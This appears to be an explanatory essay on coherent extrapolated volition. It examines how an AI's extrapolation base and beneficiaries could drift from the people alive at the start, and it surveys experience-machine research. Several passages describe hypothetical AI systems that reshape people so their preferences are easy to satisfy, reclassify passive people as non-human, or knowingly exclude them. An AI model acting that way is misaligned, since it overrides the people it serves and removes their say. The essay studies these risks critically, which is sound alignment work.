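# How coherent extrapolated volition could stop serving the humans it was built for

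## What is coherent extrapolated volition, and whom is it meant to serve?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Roughly, the AI would work out what humans would agree they want if they were better informed, thought better and had grown further together. It would then act on that agreement instead of on what people ask for today. Nobody has built such a system, and the essay contains no method for building one.

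Yudkowsky separates the technical work of giving a self-modifying machine a stable goal from the choice of what that goal should be. CEV concerns only the choice. He opposes giving the AI a list of good principles because he thinks any such list would leave out much of what people value. He illustrates this by supposing that a person's values are a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with hundreds of terms, one for each drive in human psychology. A programmer who writes down ten principles captures at most ten terms, and those imprecisely. The AI then pursues those ten and disregards the rest, so it might keep people safe but take away their liberty. Instead of using a list, CEV directs the AI to the human minds that any list would have to come from.

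Whether such a process would keep serving the original population (the people alive when it starts) depends on how each part of the definition would affect their minds and on whom the definition's "we" includes.

### Volition and decision

Fred is choosing between two closed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A, guessing that it is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who gives him box A has given him what he asked for but has not helped him. We could say this is because Fred will be disappointed, because he will later wish he had chosen differently, or because he wanted the box with the diamond all along. In this example, all three reasons favor giving him box B.

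They agree because the case is easy. The informed Fred differs from today's Fred by a single fact, so it is easy to miss that the helper has imagined a second Fred and consulted him. Imagining him is the extrapolation, and the second Fred is an idealised self. Extrapolation is harder when Fred is asked what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. In this version of the story he is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers. He would need years of education, would have to answer moral questions he cannot yet pose, and would drop many of his people's beliefs along the way. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the Freds who might result. Even so, today's Fred has wishes that bear on the matter. Although he has never seen a paperclip, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

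The essay uses "dynamic" for the procedure that leads from Fred's brain state to a statement of his volition. A programmer could write code that substitutes a potted plant for Fred and decodes the waving of its leaves, and still call it a volition extrapolator. An output described as "what Fred would want" is therefore only as reliable as the procedure's model of Fred.

### The clauses of the definition

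The 2004 definition, which Yudkowsky calls poetic, describes humanity's wish under eight conditions. Four of them change the person. The diamond case illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see and prefer a way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

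Extra knowledge and extra thinking time only add to a person, but the clause about being "more the people we wished we were" can remove something that is really in him, on the authority of another part of him. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that the explanation is a rationalisation and that Fred simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates that hope and reduces the hatred, the resulting Fred is horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, and few readers will object.

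The phrase "had grown up farther together" makes the extrapolation social. People don't develop in isolation, so the AI has to model how they would influence one another, including the pressures that make them kinder. It may leave out influences that people would judge not worth having, such as trash television. When a correspondent asked how literally to take this, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of each mind, which the AI would use to estimate what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, spending a year reflecting, and perhaps growing up for another fifty years.

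Two further clauses determine which results the AI may act on. First, the extrapolation has to converge. If humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Second, people's wishes have to cohere. This depends on the strength and clarity of their wishes as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. In a remark quoted on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a topic page of the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" tells the AI to act only on the parts of the extrapolation that agree. Many readers mistake the word for a prediction that people will agree. He later gave an example in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. If nearly everyone would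 want not to be eaten by a paperclip-making machine, but people differ over pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the choice of toppings.

The remaining clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that before determining what Fred wants, the dynamic determines which of his desires he would want it to count. Yudkowsky arbitrarily declares that "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" stands for the dynamic's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

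### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how trustworthy an extrapolation is, which he expects better theory to replace. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best available forecast gives Fred a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now, and how shaky the steps leading to it were. Fred's actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, he would agree as soon as someone explained the wish. At medium distance, he would find the conclusion obvious only after long education and argument, as with his change of heart about Steve. At long distance, the wish is incomprehensible to him.

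Distance matters most for people alive now, because it measures how far the AI has moved from anything they could endorse. In the essay's first version, the AI can veto an action on the basis of a distant extrapolation, but it needs wider agreement and a shorter distance to steer humanity into one particular future. Suppose our remote future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes they have. If spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI suspends the question, calls a programmer or shuts itself down instead of guessing.

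Yudkowsky argues that people should defer to a friend who has heard their argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and enjoy meddling. He does not apply this rule to a powerful machine. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred angrily insisted, he thinks the genie would come close to murdering Fred. This reasoning is sound for a fatal wish, but it also means that Fred's protest alone does not stop the machine from overruling him.

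### A first draft that can replace itself

The restraints just described would greatly help the original population if they were certain to apply. But Yudkowsky demoted them within two days of writing them down, because of what he wanted the first version of the procedure to be. He left both the rules and the retraction in the published text.

He calls that first version, which the programmers write, the initial dynamic. It is meant to find out what humanity would want to run in its place. The answer might be a better extrapolation procedure, a legislature, a constitution, another kind of superintelligence or nothing at all, in which case the system shuts down in an orderly way. He calls this step renormalisation: the procedure rewrites or replaces itself because people, as extrapolated, would want it to.

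Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition because he didn't trust programmers, himself included, to choose a superintelligence's values. In the Arbital article he imagines the ancient Greeks building one with their own values, which would have meant a future full of glorious deaths in battle. Today's programmers may look no better to their descendants, so he wanted any mistake of theirs to remain correctable. For the same reason, the procedure starts from humanity as a whole and not from each person separately. A collective procedure can decide to give every individual their own sphere, but one that starts with separate spheres has no way to decide collectively to change that arrangement, so any mistake its programmers made about how the spheres interact would be permanent.

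Rules of compromise are similarly hard to undo. If changing the rules requires compromise, so does abolishing compromise, and hardly anything ever changes. So Yudkowsky moved his limits on influence into what he calls auxiliary dynamics, features of a "Nice Place to Live" that humanity might choose once the procedure is running. They could still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not slow it down. The drawback is that a sufficiently strong agreement among idealised selves can rewrite everything at once, including any rule that kept the AI close to what living people understand.

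He also acknowledges a bootstrapping problem. The initial dynamic has to be good enough to answer very hard questions about its own successor, and different acceptable starting points might settle into different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He thinks this is fine so long as people end up somewhere good to live, but that helps little if the starting points differ over who counts as "people".

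### Where living people appear in the proposal

The eight clauses use "we" and "our" without defining them. Yudkowsky says that the initial dynamic should implement the volition of humankind, and that it takes into account the wishes of "those billions now in existence", including their wish to live and their wish for freedom. The programmers start with humanity's billions as they are today, but this membership can be revised. On the next round, a majority of extrapolated volitions may choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

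Arbital defines coherent extrapolated volition more tightly. The AI does what "currently existing humans" would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and weigh all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or power to change themselves. It does so only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. The article writes this hypothetical wanting as "want*". Its short list of conditions omits the earlier clause about growing up together. The extrapolation base, the set of beings whose minds the AI extrapolates, excludes other mammals and the dead, chiefly because only living people can support the project or object to it.

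In both versions, living people are the source of the wishes, but this puts them in a weaker position than it may seem. Their wish to live is extrapolated along with all their other wishes, and whether it becomes a guarantee depends on the result. The extrapolation may not even consider people individually. Yudkowsky suggests that a statistical estimate might suffice, such as 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing on some proposition. That may well be enough for the emergency first aid he mainly has in mind, but it would be a weak basis for deciding what happens to any particular person.

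He also distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what, being human, we wish we were. CEV has to capture what we wish we were as well as what we are; otherwise it would carry Fred's hatred of Steve into the future along with everything else about Fred. But humaneness is a quality that beings other than the billions of particular people alive now could have, perhaps to a greater degree. An AI that aimed at humaneness and treated humans as raw material could count a world of gentler successors as a success, whatever had happened to the people it started from.

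Yudkowsky does not endorse that outcome. He lists three things to defend, "humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature", in that order, and says he values the six billion people then alive for their lives and liberties. But he also compares them with the trillions or more who might live later, and responds that the six billion "carry the seed complexity" and should make some of the key decisions. This suggests that living people matter largely for what they lead to. The list states his motives and is not part of the definition of coherent extrapolated volition, so living humans will be protected only if their idealised selves want them to be. He expects that they will, because he thinks extrapolation favours the good in human nature, but he adds, "I'm not sure about this part."

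### Where the proposal stands now

In the essay, Yudkowsky says that the text is already obsolete and that he may scrap the whole idea in 2005. He kept the idea but narrowed its use. His later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* (copy on LessWrong, last updated August 2023), presents CEV as a goal only for people extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. He advises against it for a first attempt because the mission is open-ended, the definition is recursive, and terms such as "know more" depend on values, so the AI would already have to be good at understanding what people mean. He thinks a project's first advanced system should carry out a limited task, and that CEV might suit the second. In a note added in 2023, he went further and wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" at all.

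Two 2026 papers on what AI should aim for take approaches other than CEV. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing, but would let users and communities decide what the systems should aim for. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) discuss the limits of CEV and argue that even coherent human preferences often drive societies toward dysfunction. They would instead hold AI to a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

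People also debate CEV outside academic journals. An April 2026 LessWrong post, which drew about a hundred comments, argued that Vladimir Putin's extrapolated volition is probably not that bad. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that Yudkowsky never properly took humanity's consent into account. Shapira, who hosts her in the podcast debate *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, replies that the framework already has consent built in. That is true if consent means what people would agree to after the extrapolation has improved them, but the definition does not require permission from people as they are now.

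## How can the people an AI serves come apart from the people who were alive at the start?

In CEV, "humanity" covers three groups, which are the same people only when the process starts. People who say that an AI should serve humanity usually have just one group in mind.

Yudkowsky's extrapolation base, the set of people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, starts as everyone then alive. In later rounds, it consists of whoever meets the definition that the idealised selves have adopted by then. Under CEV, the extrapolated wishes also determine the beneficiaries, the beings whose interests the AI's actions protect.

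The people whose wishes an AI extrapolates can differ from the people it serves even when nothing has gone wrong. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old infant doesn't want to become an adult human. That plan exists only in its genes and its parents' minds, so an AI that extrapolated the infant's mind alone might turn it into something very unlike a person. He would rather have humanity's extrapolated wishes determine how infants develop. Infants would then depend completely on a result to which they contributed almost nothing.

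Someone could also deliberately choose a much smaller base. *Troubles with CEV Part2* (diegocaleiro, 2012) describes a suggestion by another LessWrong user, Phlebas, that the AI should extrapolate only Nobel Prize winners, perhaps excluding Peace Prize winners. Phlebas argued that including everybody would make the programming harder, and that a slower project would give unscrupulous programmers more time to finish first. Everyone else might still fare well under this plan, but that would depend on what the laureates' idealised selves wanted for them. Anyone who drops out of the base in a later round would likewise depend on the people still in it.

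### Four ways to drop out

A living person can stop being one of the humans an AI serves in four ways:

- The person changes until he or she no longer fits the definition of a human.
- The AI treats the idealised self as the real party and stops consulting the person it came from.
- A majority of extrapolated people adopts a definition that leaves the person out.
- The definition stays the same, but the AI applies the word "human" wrongly to a new kind of case, such as a mind running on a computer.

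What makes these possible is that the AI's own actions can affect who counts next. Write B₁ for the first extrapolation base and D₂ for the definition that its idealised selves choose for the second round. The second base is then

B₂ = {x : x satisfies D₂ when the AI looks again}.

The programmers fix B₁ before the AI does anything, but nobody fixes B₂, because the first round both produces D₂ and changes the people D₂ will apply to.

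### An example with ten people

Suppose humanity consists of ten adults who run their own lives. The programmers' rule is that anyone alive at the start counts, so these ten make up the extrapolation base.

In the first round, seven of the ten idealised selves want a better definition for the future, one that admits minds that run on computers. They think that what matters about people is their ability to direct their own lives, so they choose "a mind that directs its own life". In the same round, the idealised selves ask the AI to relieve people of drudgery, illness and worry. The AI does this so thoroughly that six of the ten are content and gradually leave every decision to it.

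When the second round begins, the AI looks for minds that direct their own lives and finds four. If a majority decides, three of those four can now set the rules for all ten people.

| Definition in force | People stay as they were | Comforts leave six people passive |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone alive at the start | 10 count | 10 count |
| A mind that directs its own life | 10 count | 4 count |

The six stop counting only when the AI applies the new definition to the changed people. They would still count under the old definition however passive they became, and all ten would have counted under the new one if they had stayed as they were.

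Of the ten people, seven had idealised selves that chose the definition and six became passive, so at least three belong to both groups. Their own idealised selves helped to write the rule that removed them, which means this was not one faction getting rid of another. The six could have outvoted the other four on anything in the first round, but they have no vote in the second and cannot vote themselves back in.

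The three people who agree are 30% of the ten people the AI started with. But if the AI looks only at the level of agreement, humanity will seem more united than before, because three out of four is 75% and seven out of ten was 70%.

A programmer who wanted to forbid this outcome would struggle to say which step to forbid. Yudkowsky described a similar difficulty in a comment on the LessWrong post *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to Death*. In his example, a programmer shows a young AI a sequence of changes and says CEV shouldn't work like this. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state the general rule against it. He isn't smart enough to answer, so he asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and it asks him for a general rule about which upgrades are safe. In the ten-person case, even a much smarter programmer would find no forbidden transition by examining the steps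 one at a time, so he would need a rule that covers the definition and the comforts together.

Four of the ten living people pass if the AI tests them as they are, but all ten might pass if it tests their idealised selves, since an improved version of a passive person may well direct its own life. The other six would then still be counted, but only through idealised selves who live quite differently from them.

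The example combines a change in people with a change in the definition. If idealised selves replaced people instead, the AI could go on consulting ten minds while ignoring ten living people, and a head count would show no loss. If the AI misapplied the word "human", it would classify six contented, motionless people as something else even though nobody had voted to change the definition.

### Would the six be harmed, and would the AI see it coming?

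Losing a place in the base does not by itself hurt anyone. The four who remain may keep protecting the six, as adults protect infants, but they could also stop, and the six would have no say in that decision.

One idea in the essay might help. Yudkowsky imagines that humankind could define a range of acceptable starting minds and require minds outside that range to grow into it. For instance, a 6-year-old would have to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding what to become next. Under such a rule, the AI would help the six recover their independence instead of excluding them. But Yudkowsky is discussing minds that have not yet reached that range. He considers it an interesting but separate question whether an older mind could choose to return to the psychology of a 6-year-old, and he does not pursue it. The six have done something close to that, though they never chose it as such.

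The AI would probably foresee this problem, but it might not prevent it. An AI that can model ten minds in detail should be able to predict that comfort will make six of them passive, and CEV is meant to look ahead for future regrets. "If we scream, the rules change," Yudkowsky writes, and if people will predictably scream later, the rules change now. But this safeguard depends on somebody objecting, and six contented people who no longer make decisions may never object. In that case, whether the rules change depends on how the ten idealised selves feel about the prospect during the first round. They could be appalled, or they could decide that a peaceful, passive life is worth the loss of a vote, in which case the AI would knowingly exclude the six.

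Looking ahead is also technically difficult because the AI's output is one of the main forces shaping the future it has to predict. Each prediction therefore depends on what the AI will do in response to it. Yudkowsky writes that he is still thinking about how to order the steps to avoid an infinite recursion. If the AI settles the definition first and the comforts afterwards, it could approve each without considering them together.

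### The snapshot objection

A more basic objection is that no real person needs to change, because extrapolation takes place in a model. When the AI works out what Fred would want without his hatred of Steve, it removes the hatred only from its model of Fred. The AI needs only a record of Fred's mind at one moment. The idealised selves could become unrecognisable as human without any change in the living people.

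Parts of the essay support this reading. Yudkowsky describes the AI's input as knowledge about a person, which might include a complete readout of the brain's state. Even when the standard of wisdom has to improve, he keeps the improvement inside the calculation. The AI calculates how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then how that wiser Fred would define it, and keeps track of the growing distance from the original.

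Hibbard (2005) read Yudkowsky's essay, published by the Singularity Institute (SIAI), as a plan to compute a "final" collective volition in advance and, if the result converged, give it to a superintelligence as its values. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, he objected that history has no final state and that people can always make further progress.

If Hibbard's interpretation is right, the objection largely succeeds. If the AI reads people's volitions only once, from a fixed base, all ten people in the example count, even if they later become passive. For the objection to succeed fully, though, the result of that reading must also contain no definition that the AI has to apply to people afterwards. Suppose the result is the instruction "protect minds that direct their own lives". The AI never consults anyone again, but it has to keep working out whom the instruction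 covers, and once the comforts have taken effect, it covers only four people. A single reading guarantees that people are counted in the base, but they are guaranteed to remain beneficiaries only if the result identifies them in a way that later changes cannot undo.

The essay as a whole does not fit very well with an AI that examines people only once. An AI that waits for people to settle their open choices has to examine them again. Yudkowsky also expects a gradual switch to direct voting once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, and he hopes CEV will give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. All of this involves consulting real people after they have lived for years under the AI's arrangements. If six of them have become passive by then, the people themselves have changed, not just a model of them. The plan for direct voting also assumes that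 people grow wiser over time, and Yudkowsky does not explain what happens to those who become less wise.

A few weeks after writing the essay, Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of the AI's relation to people in a message to SL4, a mailing list where he and others discussed the essay. In the message, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004), he rejects the idea that the collective volition is data for a separate AI to consult. The AI would regard its own decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. Those decisions could include changing the procedure, so the definition of who counts could be revised while the system runs. The snapshot reading would rule out such revision.

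He chose this design because an AI with the fixed goal of satisfying human preferences could succeed by altering people until their preferences were easy to satisfy. An AI gains nothing by altering people if it tries to decide as extrapolated humankind would. The design is an improvement because it removes a motive for making people passive. In the ten-person example, however, the AI has no such motive. It provides the comforts because the idealised selves want them, and the six become passive anyway.

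Critics of extrapolation often want the AI to stay in closer contact with people as they are. Hibbard preferred a continuing interaction between the superintelligence and humanity. An undated outline of his approach, *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, would have the AI value the long-term life satisfaction of all intelligent minds, constantly relearn how to classify humans and their emotions, and count dead people as maximally unhappy. Counting the dead this way prevents the AI from raising its score by letting unhappy people die. It would not help a living person whom the AI had reclassified as something other than human, and constant relearning gives the AI many occasions to reclassify people. The broad phrase "all intelligent minds" offers better protection, since six passive people would probably still qualify.

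In *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter would have the AI start from people's actual present values. If someone wants a blue box and doesn't know it would kill them, the commenter says the AI must manage a conflict between two values the person already has, wanting the box and wanting to live. Under this approach, no idealised self could replace anyone. But the AI would have to keep reading people's values while its own actions changed them, and six people made passive by comfort would get what passive people want. Continuing contact lets people object to what the AI does, but it also makes any change in them matter more.

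### Who raised the worry earlier

Yudkowsky raises two parts of the problem but does not connect them. In the 2004 essay he accepts that an unkind majority might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, and in his message to SL4 he warns about an AI that alters people to make them easy to satisfy. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, another message on the list, touches on replacement. It suggests that by the time anyone can build such a machine, the human race will either have ceded its power to descendants it constructed or have realised that it never had any.

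Two 2012 posts by diegocaleiro come closer to this question. In *Topics to discuss CEV*, he outlined a project he had begun at the Singularity Institute and asked readers what he had missed. In *Troubles with CEV Part1*, he argues that the machine must recognise the entities whose volitions matter to us. It therefore needs a concept of a person, and he doubts that this concept has a stable structure. He also asks whether someone would let her extrapolated self vote on her behalf, since each small gain in intelligence might remove a little of what mattered about her.

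His second post adds that an AI looking for coherence might tamper with the meaning of a word. He imagines a group of three Catholics, a Muslim and two atheists. If the AI gives "god" the same meaning whenever any of them uses it, their disagreement seems to disappear, although nobody has changed their mind. A commenter replied that if the AI had enough information about each person, forcing one meaning on everybody would make nonsense of other things they say, and the AI might lose more coherence than it gained. The reply is persuasive for words that people use often and in many settings. People use "human" this way, but almost always about familiar cases, so their usage would do little to stop the AI from choosing a convenient meaning for unfamiliar ones.

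A reader sympathetic to CEV, commenting on diegocaleiro's first post, suggested that the AI should work out how each person would develop in different circumstances and choose the best overall result. The reader also warned that this might steer people toward wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Neither the comment nor the two posts mention that wireheaded people might no longer be among those the AI is supposed to serve.

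## Could a wish for comfort be extrapolated into people who no longer count as human?

In the ten-person example, comfort makes six people passive because the example stipulates that it does. Whether a wish for comfort could do this to real people, and then cost them their place among the humans an AI serves, depends on five steps:

1. People want ease for its own sake, and not only as a rest from effort.
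2. Their idealised selves still want ease after learning more and thinking longer, and want it more than the things it displaces.
3. The AI provides it, which takes wide agreement and the absence of any rule against arranging people's lives so thoroughly.
4. People lose the capacity to choose and to make an effort, and nobody restores it.
5. The AI examines these people again and finds no human volition to serve, because its definition or its reading of "human" requires the capacities they have lost.

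The step from passivity to exclusion is the weakest, because a passive person still wants things. The earlier steps are easier to believe, and science fiction writers described them long before anyone proposed CEV. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm take over all work, forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy.

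Yudkowsky cites the story in the 2004 essay and imagines programmers who solve the technical problems of AI but choose its goal carelessly. They end up with robots that protect life and prevent pain without regard for liberty. He considers this failure unlikely, because people that careless would probably make a technical mistake first and kill everyone. CEV is supposed to avoid Williamson's outcome by taking people's love of liberty into account.

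Williamson's story differs from the chain above in two ways. Nobody in it asked for the robots' regime after careful reflection, whereas an AI running CEV would provide comfort because people's idealised selves wanted it. The robots also never stop regarding the people they look after as human, which is why they guard them so closely.

### Do people want passive comfort?

The philosopher Robert Nozick described an experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It could give you any experiences you liked by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank, and you would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life, and that they would be right to, because they want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. If so, the first step in the chain is doubtful, because people who would turn down a lifetime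 of excellent experiences are unlikely to want a lifetime of idle comfort.

Many philosophers have treated this refusal as decisive. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers lists about thirty works that state or imply this. He also surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students in August 2012. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

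Felipe De Brigard suspected that such people were defending the life they already had, whether or not it was real, so in a 2010 paper he reversed the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your brain was plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24, and told each group something different about their life outside the machine.

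| What the students learned about their real life | Share who wanted to unplug |
|---|---|
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 54% |

The prison result is no surprise, since most people would rather avoid prison whatever they think of reality. The Monaco result is more telling, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. In another version, De Brigard warned students that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay connected. He concluded that people have a status quo bias, an undue preference for keeping things as they are, and that this bias explains the refusals Nozick relied on.

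Basil Smith criticised these experiments in 2011. According to Weijers, Smith objected that the groups were small, that De Brigard said too little about his procedure, and that people who unplugged would lose their relationships as well as their familiar surroundings. Students who stay in the machine may be staying for their friends. But when Smith ran a comparable scenario with a more varied group in two countries, 71% stayed connected, so the pattern isn't limited to American students. He also doubted that any survey could settle the matter, because respondents can't adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice.

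Weijers tried to make the question fairer by asking students whether a stranger called Boris should accept a place in the machine. In one version, he balanced the scenario so that neither option was the status quo. *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides of his 2018 talk, breaks down the effect of these changes. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself raised support for the machine by 12 percentage points, neutralising the status quo raised it by another 12, and removing other distractions raised it by 16. Together, these changes lifted support by 40 points, from 16% to a little over half. Weijers concluded that a fair version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

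Weijers changed the wording of his survey in a way that bears directly on passivity. In a 2011 version, people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and just over 60% of students (75 of 124) thought Boris should connect. In a later version, people only felt as if they were making decisions, and more than half of students still thought he should connect. The two versions went to different students, so the small difference in support is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that losing real choice put many people off.

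#### When everyone else has already accepted

For his 2018 survey, Weijers recruited American adults through Amazon's online work marketplace. He offered them a permanent place in a machine that served one person at a time, so everybody they met inside would be simulated. Of 140 people, 42% said accepting would be the best thing for themselves. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own, 68% said they should accept.

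An AI that acts for the whole of humanity would put people in something close to the second situation, because it would offer comfort to everyone rather than to one person. If most people accept, those who refuse lose much of their reason for refusing, so support for comfort could rise because others have chosen it. Weijers estimates that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable to people. His respondents may also have taken their families' choice as a sign that the machines were good, which would produce the same rise for a different reason.

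He also found that people in the first group were more likely to choose the machine if they had felt depressed during the past week, were interested in virtual reality or disliked questions with several possible answers. He calls this analysis fishing because he tried many factors without correcting for how many he tested. Still, if the link with depression holds up, some people who choose the machine want to escape misery more than they want permanent ease. An AI could relieve that misery without changing the rest of their lives.

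De Brigard still holds his view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. He also points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning in what they do there. Some philosophers answer with what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls the expertise objection, which gives more weight to the judgement of people trained to think about such cases than to a survey of students. The objection has some force here because idealised selves are supposed to have thought much longer than anyone answering a questionnaire, so a careful philosopher may be closer to them than a first-year student.

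None of these people chose passive comfort. Weijers's machine offers remarkable experiences in which users feel that they strive for goals, face tough situations and even grieve. They would be motionless but would not feel idle. So the surveys support only the claim that a large minority, and under some conditions a majority, would give up real activity if they could keep the feeling of it. A machine that offered only rest might attract far fewer. To satisfy these respondents, an AI would also have to keep their minds busy, so they would be less likely to lose every capacity for effort.

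### Would the wish survive extrapolation?

CEV doesn't act on what people say in surveys, and Yudkowsky notes that we may want things we do not want to want. Someone who spends every evening on the sofa may wish to be a person who practises the piano, and the clause about being "more the people we wished we were" would then favour the piano. The same clause would make driven people more restful if they wished they could sit still for an evening. The Arbital article gives idealised selves greater self-control, but also raises the question of which parts of a person should control which other parts. The definition of CEV doesn't settle that question in favour of effort.

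Reflection could therefore lead people to want more comfort or more self-reliance. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky lists ordinary practices that our wiser selves might one day regard as crimes against humanity. One is living without access to sandestins, the magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy stories, which implies that making people do their own chores is an outrage. Others are buying mass-manufactured tools and not knowing the basic laws of physics, which suggest that our wiser selves might be appalled at how little we do for ourselves. Yudkowsky offers these conflicting judgments only as possibilities.

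*Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) asks whether, if human society degenerated, an AI running CEV would explore other star systems or spend its resources on luxury homes and sports cars. Özkural's worry is that what people want could become trivial. But people who want sports cars still have plans, rivalries and opinions. No sensible test would find that they had lost their volition, so CEV would still have humans to serve.

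#### Blissed out by accident

The Arbital article gives two reasons against having an AI avoid all this by forecasting what people will think in a thousand years and adopting their opinions. The AI's own actions would affect the forecast. And if the AI did nothing, everyone might by then have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their brains. They would really approve of bliss, but because their approval resulted from an accident, it would not be evidence of whether bliss was a good choice.

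*Technology will destroy human nature*, a 2012 essay by Kaj Sotala, describes how such an accident could happen without anyone choosing the end result. Someone who is repelled by permanent bliss might, on a bad day, adjust their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss would then seem less objectionable, so they would adjust a little more, and each small change would weaken their objection to the next. They would also see other people who are never unhappy and know that the option is always open.

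To exclude changes of this kind, the Arbital article accepts only certain causes of moral change, such as learning new facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. Adjusting one's mood is not on the list. If the AI applies this standard properly, even a sincere liking for bliss would not count as progress if it came from repeated mood changes.

CEV would, however, count a liking for ease that came from argument. Some philosophers hold that pleasant experience is the only thing that makes a life go well. Our idealised selves would hear their full case, and would also hear that status quo bias inflates our reluctance to plug into an experience machine. In Weijers's survey, 84% of students preferred reality. If a large part of that preference is bias, better thinking should remove that part, and CEV is designed to credit better thinking. How much of the preference would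 remain is unknown. Surveys that reduce the bias come out close to even, and the AI is not supposed to act on a question that divides humanity evenly.

Yudkowsky says that in that event the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself." That is, it should keep several good enough futures available, so that people could choose ease or continued effort. This would stop the AI from imposing comfort on everyone, but it would not protect those who chose comfort from its later effects on them.

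### The part of us that says "Yuck"

People who hear about CEV often imagine it choosing something dreadful. Yudkowsky replies that extrapolation works through the part of you that reacts to the imagined outcome. If you picture humanity sinking into mindless comfort and think "Yuck, I don't want that to happen", your disgust is as much a fact about you as your wish for comfort, so the AI has it as evidence. He makes the same point to people who say that humans are rotten. They must be comparing humans with something better, and that idea also came from a human mind.

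An AI that detected people's craving for ease and served only that craving would not be running CEV, because it would be ignoring what people think about their cravings. This fully answers one version of the worry, held by critics who assume the AI would behave this way.

But the reply shows only that the extrapolation includes the recoil among its inputs. The recoil may not survive the process, just as Fred's strong hatred of Steve does not. Suppose that Fred also despises idleness. The AI finds that he picked up this contempt from a harsh father, that it makes him cruel to his sick brother, and that he wishes he were gentler, so it reduces the contempt. The gentler Fred feels nothing in particular about a life of permanent ease. He may decide against it for other reasons, but he no longer has the reaction Yudkowsky relied on, and the AI removed it by a procedure that most readers accepted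 in the case of Steve.

The recoil could also fade through familiarity. An idealised self may be the product of decades of modelled life. If the model sets those decades in comfortable surroundings, the idealised self would get used to them, as people do. Everyone else in the model would too, so nobody's disapproval would be left to sustain the recoil.

Whether the AI should respect Fred's original disgust depends on how it disappeared. If he learned facts or heard arguments that showed the disgust was a mistake, then by CEV's own standard the AI should follow his later view. If he just got used to ease, his later approval is no better evidence than that of Arbital's accidentally blissful people. The two causes are hard to separate in a model of a long life, because Fred hears a good argument for rest while he is growing fond of resting, and the fondness makes the argument seem better. An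 AI could try to separate them by modelling a second Fred who hears every argument but never gets the comfort. If the second Fred is still disgusted, the first one's contentment is probably habit. The essay doesn't require the AI to make this comparison.

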